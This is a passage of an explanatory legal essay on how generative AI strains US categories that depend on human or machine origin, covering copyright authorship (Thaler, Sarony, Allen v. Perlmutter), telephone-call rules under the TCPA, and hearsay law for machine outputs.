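# Human or machine: how generative AI strains legal categories in copyright, telephone and evidence law

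## Why the law sorts things by human or machine origin

Many legal rules depend on whether a person or a machine produced something. In the United States, copyright protects a picture only if a person created it. Federal law restricts telephone calls that use an artificial or recorded voice more tightly than calls in which a person speaks, and the hearsay rule, which keeps second-hand statements out of court, covers only statements made by people. For most of the twentieth century these distinctions were easy to make, because a camera, an answering machine and a thermometer each did one narrow job, and it was usually obvious what the person had done and what the machine had done.

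Generative models have made the line between human and machine origin hard to draw. A developer trains such a model on large amounts of data, and the model then produces new text, images, sound or video, usually in response to an instruction called a prompt. The output resembles what people write, draw or say, but no person chose the particular words, and there may be no earlier copy of them. Judges and regulators must either classify such output as human or machine, or ask a different question.

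### Origin as a stand-in

The people who wrote these rules used human or machine origin as a stand-in for something they cared about but could not easily measure case by case.

Copyright is meant to encourage creative work that people might not undertake without a reward. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, repeated the Supreme Court's explanation that copyright exists "to encourage the production of works that others might reproduce more cheaply". A novelist who spends a year on a book that anyone can copy in a minute needs some assurance of payment. A court cannot find out whether a given novelist would have written the book anyway, but it can find out whether the book had a human author, and humans can respond to incentives. Machines, the judges observed, "do not respond to economic incentives". They based their holding on the wording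 of the statute and discussed incentives in answer to the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who feared that refusing copyright to a machine's work would discourage the people who build and run machines. The judges replied that those people can still claim copyright in what they make with a machine's assistance. They also conceded that someone might one day build a creative non-human that responds to incentives, and they left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

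The reasoning is clearest in telephone law, because lawmakers wrote it down. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), the bill that became the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), described machines that dialled numbers and played a message. Each could dial as many as 1,000 numbers a day, and more than 180,000 solicitors were using them to call over 7 million Americans daily. That is about forty people per solicitor, far fewer than a single machine could call, which suggests that the committee was as worried about the machines' capacity as about the calls already being made. The report also explained why a recorded call was worse than a call from a salesperson. The machine could not interact with the customer "except in preprogrammed ways", and the caller never had to "feel the frustration of the called party". Using live salespeople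 limited the number of calls, because they tire of angry strangers and their employers pay for every minute.

Congress might have banned annoying calls directly, but deciding which calls are annoying means judging what callers say, which is risky under the First Amendment. The committee stressed that its bill regulated the manner of speaking and applied equally to commercial, political and charitable messages. A court can check what kind of voice was on the line without weighing the message. The distinction was crude in places, because the same equipment could place calls that the bill treated differently. *Not Everyone Hates Those Computerized Phone Calls*, a December 1991 *Los Angeles Times* report on the bill, noted that sales calls with only a recorded message faced a flat ban, while firms whose machines dialled and then handed the customer to a live operator had more leeway. Congress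 seems to have known that the rule did not fit the problem exactly, since it found in the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* that regulators should have the flexibility to write different rules for automated calls that turned out not to be a nuisance.

Evidence law uses human origin as a proxy for whether the other side can test a source. The committee that drafted the federal rules, whose notes appear in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), worried about a witness's perception, memory and narration. It named an oath, the witness's presence before the judge or jury, and cross-examination as the ideal conditions for testimony. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove what it states, and the rule against it exists mainly because the speaker met none of these conditions. A breath-testing machine cannot take an oath, and jurors cannot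 judge its demeanor, so a rule built around those conditions was of little use against one.

The drafters acknowledged that much evidence that falls short of the three conditions may be "inherently superior" to much that meets them. They considered letting judges weigh each out-of-court statement on its merits, but rejected the idea because it would give judges too much discretion, make rulings harder to predict and complicate preparation for trial. This is a fair defence of stand-ins in general, since a rough rule that people know in advance may do more good than a more precise judgment that nobody can foresee.

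The defence of sorting by origin is weaker when the things being sorted differ only in origin. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, recounts the trial of a man arrested near the Mexican border. To show that the arrest took place on the American side, prosecutors used a Google Earth map on which the software had placed a digital tack at the officer's satellite coordinates. The appeals court accepted that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but it treated this one much like a physical object because software had placed it. Jurors had the same reasons to question the tack's location either way. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machines with animals and absent human speakers, as sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. On that view, whether a source is a person matters much less than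 how the opponent can test it.

### How a generative model produces its output

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes the neural network at the core of generative AI as a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The formula 2x + 5 is a very small example. Changing the 2 and the 5 gives a different result for the same input. A modern network has billions of these adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

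Training a language model sets its weights. The training software has the network predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of existing text from the tokens before it, then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The Copyright Office uses the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" more likely after "There are few", while training on a sentence from another book that begins "There are few sights sadder" pushes the same weights towards "sights". After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold a general picture of which words tend to follow which. Developers want this general picture rather than a store of memorised passages, although models do sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text.

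To generate text, the system runs the network on a prompt to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Many systems then pick at random among the likeliest tokens, add the chosen one to the text and run the network again. In an invented example, the text so far is "I'm calling about your", and the network gives "account" 40 per cent, "recent" 25 per cent and "order" 15 per cent, with the rest spread over many other words. About one run in four continues with "recent", which changes the probabilities of all later words. If just two words were equally likely at each of ten steps, one prompt could lead to 1,024 different sentences.

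Developers can remove most of the chance from an AI system's output. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that outputs may vary "even with an identical prompt", but that some systems let a user fix the "seed", the number that starts the random process. A user of the image generator Midjourney who repeats a prompt with the same seed gets nearly identical pictures. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but the user still can't foresee the picture without running the system.

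The same principles apply to sound. An automated telephone agent commonly chains several models. One turns the customer's speech into text, a language model generates a reply, and a speech model turns the reply into audio, often playing the first words while the rest of the sentence is still being generated. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces audio. Both designs generate the audio moments before the customer hears it. The voice may resemble a real person's, because developers train speech models on recordings of people, but no person spoke the sentence the customer hears.

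### What the older rules took for granted

Copyright officials long assumed that a computer contributes nothing of its own. In 1978 a national commission, which Congress had set up to study copyright and new technology, compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. It called the computer "an inert instrument", capable of "doing only what it is directed to do", in a passage that the D.C. Circuit quotes. That was a reasonable description of 1970s software, in which a programmer had written out each step. A generative model follows its code just as strictly, but its output depends on a random draw and on weights that no programmer wrote by hand. Users also leave much unspecified. Someone who asks for a "cartoon spaceship" has not specified its shape, colours or background, and the U.S. Copyright Office says that systems may also add things nobody requested and omit things that somebody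 did.

Abraham Kaminstein, the head of the Copyright Office, had seen the difficulty well before the commission dismissed it. In the office's annual report for 1965, he wrote that the crucial question was whether the computer merely assisted a human author or whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. For decades afterwards, almost nothing plausibly fit the second description.

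Telephone law rested on the assumption that a voice with no live speaker behind it came from something prepared beforehand. The Senate Commerce Committee's complaint about "preprogrammed" interaction depends on that assumption, and so does the word "prerecorded" in the statute. Congress paired that word with "artificial" and defined neither. A generated voice, however, can answer a question that nobody planned for, and it can end the call when the customer asks, which the machines of 1991 could not do. But no human caller feels the customer's irritation, and a company can run as many calls at once as it will pay for. A company once had to pay people to make calls that could respond to the customer. Now it can make such calls cheaply, and it is not obvious whether the people who receive them are better or worse off.

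Evidence law assumed that instruments do not make assertions. A thermometer shows a reading, and people draw conclusions from it. The drafters of the federal rules wrote that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one". A generated sentence such as "your contract ends on Friday" has the form of an assertion, and a listener will take it as one. The system produced it because those words were probable in that context, which is different from checking the contract. It is hard to say whether anyone intended the assertion.

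Roth would treat a machine as a source with credibility at stake when doing so helps jurors reach accurate decisions, whatever goes on inside the machine. Once a witness has shown that a bloodstained knife is the right one, jurors can examine it themselves, but with a claim they depend on whatever made it. Machine claims carry what Roth calls "black box" dangers, because the design may lead to falsehoods, the output may be ambiguous, or the analysis may be wrong. Calling the programmer to testify as the true speaker does not remove these dangers, since the programmer did not observe the event and often cannot predict what the program will produce. Roth was writing in 2017, largely about devices such as breath testers and DNA software, but her argument applies more strongly to a system that can produce a sentence on any subject.

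### One telephone call

A single call can raise all of these difficulties. Suppose a company that sells home internet service sets up an AI agent to telephone its customers. An employee writes a one-page prompt telling it to be friendly, offer the faster plan and never discount it by more than 20 per cent. The agent calls a customer in a synthetic voice. She mentions that her father has just moved in and watches films all day. Within a second the agent works this into a sales pitch that is not in the prompt, and adds that she can cancel at any time without a fee. She agrees. Four months later she cancels and the company bills her for a fee. The dispute reaches court, along with a transcript that another model produced from the audio.

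If a rival company copies the pitch, it matters who wrote it. The employee wrote a page of instructions, the customer supplied the details about the father and the films, and the model's developer knew nothing about any of them.

It is unclear whether the call was live. The customer had a real-time conversation with something that answered what she said, but no person at the company was on the line, and perhaps none knew that the call was taking place.

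The customer wants to use the transcript to show that the company promised free cancellation, which raises the question of whether the transcript is testimony. She can take the oath and answer questions about her half of the conversation, but the system that produced the other half can do neither, at least in any sense the drafters had in mind. The accuracy of both halves also depends on the model that transcribed them.

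### How much a decision weighs

Courts and agencies have already addressed parts of this call, but some of their decisions carry much more legal force than others. A *ruling* is a court's decision on a question in a case before it. It binds the parties, and a published ruling by a federal appeals court also binds the trial courts in its region.

An *agency interpretation* is a government body's reading of a statute it administers, such as the Copyright Office's reading of the Copyright Act or the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the TCPA. Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must "exercise independent judgment" about what a statute means, so the agency's view is not binding. It can still influence a court, as in *Thaler*, where the D.C. Circuit inferred that Congress had adopted the Copyright Office's settled understanding of "author" when it reused the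 word in the 1976 Act.

*Persuasive authority* is anything a court may follow because it finds the reasoning convincing, not because it has to. It includes rulings from other regions or countries and the Copyright Office's reports on AI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* that the training report does not bind courts but may persuade them.

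A *motion to dismiss* is a defendant's request, early in a lawsuit, that the judge end the case because the plaintiff's allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. Many of the early decisions on generative AI are rulings on such motions, and it is easy to read too much into them. If the customer sued over the call and the judge refused to dismiss her claim, she could then try to prove it, but the company could still win.

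## Whether a machine can be an author

American courts faced an early version of this question in the 1880s, over a photograph. Napoleon Sarony, a New York portrait photographer, took a picture of Oscar Wilde in 1882, and sued a lithography company that had printed 85,000 copies of it. Congress had added photographs to the copyright statute in 1865, according to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)*, Ginsburg's (2020) collection of documents on the case. The company therefore could not deny that the statute covered the picture, so it argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs. The Constitution allows exclusive rights in the "Writings" of "Authors", and the company claimed that a photograph was not a writing and had no author.

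On this argument, a painter or engraver put their own idea into a picture, while a photographer only transferred the features of something that already existed to a plate. Inventors might deserve patents on the chemicals and the camera, but the rest of the process was "merely mechanical, with no place for novelty, invention or originality". The best photograph was the most accurate one. The day after the parties submitted the case, the *New York Times* ran a commentary headed "Did Sarony Invent Oscar Wilde?"

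The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), found for the photographer. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and it noted that the first Congress had protected maps and charts, so the Constitution's term "writings" had never meant only books. Sarony had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court concluded that the picture came from Sarony's "own original mental conception" and that he had used the camera to give it visible form.

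The justices left open whether every photograph has an author. They allowed that the company might be right about "the ordinary production of a photograph", but wrote that on this point "we decide nothing". They also drew on an English case from the year before, in which the owners of a London studio had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team and then claimed authorship of the picture. The English judges held that the employee was the author because he had taken it. Owning the studio was not enough, which is relevant when a claimant's only link to a picture is owning the machine that produced it.

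### The computer as a camera

The National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works, which called the computer an inert instrument, treated it the same way in its *Final Report* (1978). It concluded that copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced", whatever device the person uses, and that the author is whoever employs the computer. The programmer does not become the author of what someone else makes with the program, just as a novelist does not become the author of a translation. The Copyright Office already took a similar approach. Its examiners asked composers who had used a computer how they had used it, and registered the music only if the composer had exercised enough control over it.

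The commission set aside the possibility of a machine that works on its own as too speculative, citing a letter from John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Its report is therefore good evidence of how informed people saw computers in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about generative models. The commissioners seem to have known this, since they recommended no new law but asked Congress to keep watching.

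### Thaler's application

Stephen Thaler set out to get a ruling on the case that the commission had put aside. His picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, came from a system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He applied to register it on 3 November 2018. (The D.C. Circuit gives a date in May 2019, which the form lists as a decision date.)

The form, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), lists the Creativity Machine as author and describes the work as "Created autonomously by machine". It lists Thaler only as the claimant and gives "Ownership of the machine" as the reason he owns the copyright. The box for a work made for hire, the category for works that employees create for employers, is marked "Yes".

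The Office refused in August 2019 because the work lacked human authorship. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, asked it to reconsider. He agreed that an AI had generated the picture autonomously, but argued that the rule was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute. He pointed to Britain, which gives copyright in computer-generated works to the person who made the necessary arrangements. He also warned that the Office knew about the machine only because Thaler had disclosed it. Someone less candid could register a machine's work by listing themselves as the author, so the rule rewarded dishonesty. This seems to me his most practical objection, and the Office did not answer it in its replies.

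The Office refused again in March 2020, and its Review Board issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted much of the decision in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. The Board accepted Thaler's statement that no human had contributed, so it did not decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

### The district court and the monkey's photographs

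Thaler sued, and Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal on 18 August 2023. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, reprints her ruling. Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She read the Sarony case as depending on the photographer's creative control, and she noted that under the 1909 Copyright Act only a "person" could secure a copyright. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the same Act treated employers, including companies, as authors.

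The Review Board had known of no American court ruling on whether an AI could be an author under copyright law, and Howell relied on cases about other non-human creators. In one, the claimants believed celestial beings had dictated a book. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the copyright, but only because people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers. In another, the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, refused copyright in a garden whose form came from nature.

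The best known of these cases is *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a suit in the name of a crested macaque that had photographed himself. The Ninth Circuit ruled that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, partly because the Act's references to an author's widow and children imply a human being. People often cite the case for the rule that a monkey cannot hold a copyright, and the Review Board came close to doing so, but the court ruled only on the right to sue and did not decide whether the photographs had an author.

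Thaler now argued that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" to make the picture. Howell replied that a court reviewing an agency's decision must use the facts the agency had, and Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked alone.

### The clues in the statute

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the panel, gathered the provisions that mention authors or machines and asked what kind of author would fit them all. She wisely added that no single provision sets a condition every author must meet, since some provisions are much better evidence of what an author is than others.

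A copyright belongs to its author from the moment of creation, so a thing that cannot own property seems unable to be an author. Abbott had conceded in 2019 that a machine cannot own anything. But the judges gave an example of authors who could not own their copyrights. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books written by married women, although the law barred these women from owning the copyrights.

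Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit the right to cancel an old transfer. A machine has no lifespan or heirs, but neither does a company, and the Act sets a fixed term for works made for hire: 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Millett described this as roughly a human span. There is some support for her view, since a work whose author died 25 years after publishing it would also be protected for 95 years from publication. But the fixed term also means, as Abbott argued, that Congress already had a term for works with no lifespan to measure.

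Whoever transfers a copyright must sign for it, but this is weak evidence that an author must be human. The signature is the owner's, and on Thaler's theory the owner was Thaler, who can sign. The reference to an author's nationality and domicile is no stronger, because that provision protects unpublished works regardless of either. Thaler's form lists the machine's domicile as the United States.

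A joint work requires two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions, and Millett wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". This clue is more interesting than those about who handles the rights afterwards, because it concerns how a work gets made. But it covers only joint works, and the panel cited no evidence for its claim that machines lack minds.

The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions that people use to bring about a result, and it treats a machine as something with an owner who may need to get it repaired. I think this is the strongest clue because it is the only one directly about machines. If "author" included machines, the same statute would treat them as both creators and equipment. Even if Congress was not thinking about machines that generate pictures in 1976, that would also weaken Thaler's argument, because it gives no reason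 to think Congress meant to include them.

The panel also relied on its inference that Congress had adopted the Copyright Office's settled understanding of "author". "Settled" somewhat overstates it, since the Office had put the rule in its manual only in 1973. The commission's report came out two years after the Act, so the judges also cited summaries of commission meetings from 1975 and 1976, at which nobody had proposed that computers could be authors.

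### Companies as authors

Thaler's best textual argument was that "author" in the Act cannot mean only human beings. When an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer "is considered the author", and the employer is often a company. Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, so its work belonged to him.

The Review Board answered that a work made for hire needs a contract, which a machine cannot make. Howell answered that the doctrine decides who owns a copyright and cannot create one where none exists. Millett reasoned that Congress wrote only that employers are "considered" authors, not that they are authors, and that this wording lets a human creator's rights pass to the employer instantly.

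*Thaler v. Perlmutter: Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?*, an April 2025 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, welcomed the result but found this reading laboured, because American law has for over a century treated the employer as the author from the start, with no transfer from the employee. That criticism seems right to me, and Millett's stress on one word is weak support for the ruling. But the ruling does not need it. A company makes things through its staff, so a person wrote or drew the work behind an ordinary corporate copyright. Thaler had told the Office that no such person was behind his picture. Abbott replied that the Office does not ask companies to identify one, but this shows that the Office assumes a human was involved, not that it would accept a work without one.

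### The petition to the Supreme Court

The D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and Abbott petitioned the Supreme Court that October. Several of his arguments concerned chance and control. Courts protect lucky photographs, and a photographer who takes pictures at random all day is still their author. In 1951 a federal appeals court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could copyright the accidental variation. Abbott asked why users of AI should have to show more control than photographers.

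The photographer presses the shutter, and in the thunder example the judges supposed that the copyist would adopt the accident as his own. Both examples support treating the user, not the machine, as the author. Thaler had given up that claim by insisting that the machine worked alone, so the question, though a good one, belongs to a different case.

Abbott also invoked accession, the old property rule by which the owner of a cow owns her calf. On this view, a picture belongs to the owner of the machine that made it. Howell had already answered arguments of this kind by reasoning that if no copyright exists, there is nothing to own. Thaler could own a canvas that his machine had painted, but that would not give him the right to stop other people copying the picture.

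The government urged the Court not to take the case. Its brief kept to the wording of the statute, avoided arguments about innovation, and presented the dispute as narrow and its facts as unusual (Crouch, 2026, *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*). On 2 March 2026 the Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal does not endorse the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and another appeals court could still disagree with it, though the Seventh Circuit had already written in the garden case that authors must be human.

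### What remains undecided

No court has ruled on whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. The Copyright Office argued that it does, but the D.C. Circuit relied on the Copyright Act and did not reach the question. If the requirement comes only from the Act, Congress can amend it to protect machine-made works, but it probably cannot do so under its copyright power if the word "Authors" in the Constitution means human beings. The Sarony decision could support that reading, since it was a constitutional ruling and upheld protection for photographs only "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions".

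The courts also left open whether Thaler himself could have been the author. The D.C. Circuit held that he had waived the argument because he defended it on appeal with a single sentence. Elsewhere in the opinion, Millett wrote that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Those can be three different people, as they were in the telephone call with the AI sales agent, and she did not say how to choose between them.

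The Kluwer critic concluded from this passage that the requirement is largely symbolic, because an applicant need only name a person in place of the machine. That holds when the Office accepts that person as the author, but in 2023 it refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book that listed a human author. The issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter* is how much the named person must contribute. The applicant in that case, unlike Thaler, claims to be the author.

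## How much a person must contribute to own generated work

In 2022 Jason Allen won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. He named himself as author on the copyright application and later told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued.

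The Office decides such claims by asking whether a person determined the expressive elements of the work. It derived this control test, which does not appear in the Copyright Act, from older decisions about authorship, and set it out most fully in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. A person who passes the test owns the copyright in whatever they determined, regardless of the tool, but nobody owns the copyright in the parts that the software determined.

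### Why a prompt counts as an instruction

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, but nobody may copy another painter's picture of one. In the Copyright Office's view, a prompt supplies the idea and the model determines the expression.

Staff at the US Copyright Office tested an image generator with a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with some instructions about lighting and style. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists details in the picture that the prompt had not requested, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, some clothes under the robe and a human hand. Gilbert + Tobin's *If Warhol Used a Computer to Create Art, Why Not AI?* notes that the picture lacked the panelled wood setting the prompt had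 asked for. One image is weak evidence about image generators in general, but few people who have used them will be surprised by the result. The Office added that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which further weakens the user's control.

Older cases about commissioned work point the same way. The U.S. Copyright Office cites several in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in Allen's lawsuit. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks her employer's software should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In another, a home builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail could be the author of the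 combined map, because the printer had only to transcribe it. On this view, an author may have someone else carry out the work as long as that person's part is "rote or mechanical transcription".

These cases are a good guide to what counts as giving instructions, but in the disputes over software and floor plans, another person had done the coding or drawing, so the court was in effect choosing between two people. When Midjourney does the drawing, there is no second person, and refusing the user means that nobody owns the picture. A judge might reasonably require a smaller contribution from the user when there is no rival author. The government would presumably answer that the Act protects only what an author created, and that the lack of a rival author does not turn an idea into expression.

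The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, disputes the claim that prompts contain only ideas. American courts protect original combinations of ideas, and they can find that one novel infringes another if it takes enough of the plot, themes, setting and sequence, even if no sentences match. On Sookman's argument, if a user writes a detailed plot into a prompt and gets back a story that follows it, the story contains the user's protected work, even though the model produced all the wording. This seems right for stories and hard for the US Copyright Office to reject, since the Office accepts that users keep their rights in their own writing when it appears in the output. The argument is weaker for pictures, because a written description leaves out most of what the viewer sees.

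### What the Office will register

A user's own work can survive in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and put the drawing through the image generator Stable Diffusion with text prompts, producing *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered it. Copyright Alliance reports that the registration rests on the parts of the drawing still visible in the result, such as the mask's outline, the arrangement of the stems and buds, and the four leaves. Kashtanova had to give up any claim to the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and to the lighting and shadow in the background. Kashtanova claimed only what the drawing had contributed, whereas the home builder, whose thumbnail sketch got him nothing, wanted a share in the finished plans.

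Law360's *Artist Seeks Copyright of AI* (2023) reports that Kashtanova's lawyers told the Office the image was "not random", since anyone who used the same models with the same text and drawing would get the same result. That is true of a system with a fixed seed, but being able to repeat a result does not mean the user determined it, just as a person who gets the same song each time from a jukebox button did not write the song.

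A user can also own the arrangement of generated pieces. Before *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova had registered a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn* without mentioning that Midjourney had produced the pictures. When the Office found out, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one in February 2023. The new registration covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the images and words on each page. It did not cover the individual images, although Kashtanova described making them by trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". Copying a page of the comic would therefore infringe, but printing a single picture from it on a shirt probably would not.

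The Office took the same approach within a single picture when it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, began with a generated image and changed it piece by piece using a technique called inpainting. About 35 times, he marked a region, described what should go there, had the model fill only that region, and chose among the results. The Office at first refused registration, then granted it after he sent a time-lapse recording of the process. The registration treats the picture rather like a collage, covering his selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material but not any one piece.

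The remaining way to get protection is to change the output by hand. Allen had used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust cosmetic details in the Midjourney picture, and the examiner accepted that this "added new creative authorship". The Office would have considered registering those changes. It also told Kashtanova that edits to individual images could qualify for protection if they were creative enough.

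How much a person must contribute remains unclear. *Feist*, the Supreme Court's 1991 decision about a telephone directory, requires only a "minimal level of creativity", so modest arrangement or retouching should be enough. But the Copyright Office assesses each application on its facts, and *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) criticizes it for never stating the threshold in its decisions. Applicants can learn more from *Rose Enigma* and Keirsey's cheese image than from the Office's general statements.

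### The duty to disclaim generated parts

An applicant whose work contains more than a trivial amount of generated material must disclose it and exclude it from the copyright claim. The government presents this as an old rule. Someone who publishes a public-domain novel with a new introduction must exclude the novel, and forms from as early as 1909 asked applicants to identify the new matter in a new version. The exclusion usually needs only a few words, such as "some preexisting material", and the Copyright Office does not want a list of tools or percentages.

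People still register works even though they must disclaim the AI-generated parts. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and its lawyers put the figure in the thousands by January 2026.

The duty to disclose AI use is weak because the Office usually has only the applicant's word. Allen's form did not mention AI, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture was in the news. Stephen Thaler's lawyer had complained of the same problem. The main deterrent is that a court can later throw out a registration if the applicant knowingly left out something that mattered. A federal court in New Mexico did so in 2023 to an artist who had failed to exclude material that somebody else had created. A certificate is useful in a lawsuit because it creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid, so anyone with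 a valuable picture has a reason to be honest. A person who never expects to sue has much less reason.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Each prompt Allen gave Midjourney produced four candidate images. He chose one and used the "variations" feature to make four more with a similar style and composition, and eventually he had one he found acceptable. He then raised its resolution, retouched it in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another program.

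Allen refused to show the U.S. Copyright Office his prompts, comparing disclosure to "explaining a magic trick". He said only that they covered the subject, tone, colours, composition, how lifelike the image should be and so on. The examiner offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office refused registration three times, the last in *Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* on 5 September 2023.

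Allen sued in September 2024 and asked the court for judgment in August 2025. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) sets out his arguments. He says the law requires only a spark of creativity, which a picture that won a state art competition obviously has. Napoleon Sarony's creative choices made him the author of a photograph, although a machine formed the image, and Allen says he made creative choices too. In his view, the Copyright Act does not limit the tools an author may use. He also accuses the Office of turning Abraham Kaminstein's 1965 remark about computers and authorship into a legal requirement that Congress never passed. Finally, he argues that he would pass even the Office's test, since the Office acknowledged how much his prompts had covered.

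The government's lawyers reply that they never called the picture uncreative, and that the dispute is over whose creativity it was. They argue that Allen supplied ideas and approved a result, like an art collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. They quote guidance in which Midjourney recommended short, simple prompts and warned users that anything left out would be "randomized" and that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. They add that the 624 attempts show how little each prompt controlled, and that the Supreme Court in *Feist* refused to reward effort alone.

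To show that effort is irrelevant, the government quotes an appeals court decision that judges should "look only at the final product, not the process". But the control test depends on the process. Two identical pictures can have different legal status if a person painted one and a model generated the other. The two positions can be reconciled, because the source of the expression can matter legally even if the amount of effort does not. Still, the quotation is awkward for an agency that asked Allen for his prompts.

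Allen's larger difficulty is that the judge could accept the argument in his motion, that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions, and he still might not get the registration he applied for. Copyright would cover those parts, but the Office could insist that he disclaim the rest, and he has refused to disclaim anything. He therefore needs to be the author of nearly everything in the Midjourney image, and evidence of that would have to come mostly from the prompts he kept secret. His court papers describe more specific instructions, including women in Victorian dresses singing opera in space helmets, but the judge, as in Thaler's case, looks only at what the agency had before it.

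The standard of review also favours the government. Judge William Martinez must decide for himself what "author" means in the Act. But courts defer to an agency's findings of fact, and the government says the finding that Allen's prompts did not control the image is factual. It also says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered.

No one had reported a ruling in *Allen v. Perlmutter* by early December 2026. The newest entry on Law360's running page on the case dates from January 2026, when the government filed its brief. Edward Lee, a law professor supporting Allen, told the court that it was the first to review the Copyright Office's test for works made by prompting. An appeal from Martinez's decision would go to the Tenth Circuit, which covers six states.

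### Is prompting like using a camera?

Allen's comparison with photography is serious because courts have been generous to photographers. In 1921 Judge Learned Hand wrote that even the simplest photograph shows the personal influence of its author. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this statement to an earlier opinion by Justice Holmes. A tourist gets a copyright in a phone snapshot, and Allen asks why he himself should get none after 624 attempts.

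The best answer is that the tourist determines almost everything in the frame by choosing where to stand, which way to point the phone and when to tap. Another person making the same choices at the same instant would get nearly the same photograph. A prompt leaves most of the picture undecided. The government's exhibits include twelve Midjourney images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", all green ceramic owls, with different shapes, shades and eyes. The tourist does less work than Allen did in prompting, but she decides more of what the viewer sees.

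Allen could say that he is no worse off than photographers, who do not create the things they photograph. But photographers don't own those things either. The government cites a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church, in which the court held that the copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the church or the blue sky. By the same reasoning, Allen might own a thin copyright in the particular combination of elements that his prompts actually determined. This is roughly Sookman's position, and it seems a better argument than Allen's.

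A photographer never has to disclaim the church behind the subject, because the rule exempts unclaimable material that is obvious from looking at the work. Everyone knows that the photographer did not design the church, but nobody can tell by looking at a generated opera scene which parts its maker decided on.

*Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock* offers the simplest approach, which is to treat an AI system as a tool like a paintbrush, a saxophone or a word processor, so that the person who used it is the author. That works when the user's movements determine what the tool produces. The Copyright Office accepts the approach in those cases, and says that using AI to assist rather than replace human creativity doesn't affect protection. The dispute is whether image generators, used as Allen used one, are tools in that sense.

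### Chance in art

Some commenters on the Office's plans pointed out that artists often do not know what they will get. Jackson Pollock could own a painting without knowing exactly where flicked paint would land, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running on a tripod can own the result without choosing when a fox walks past.

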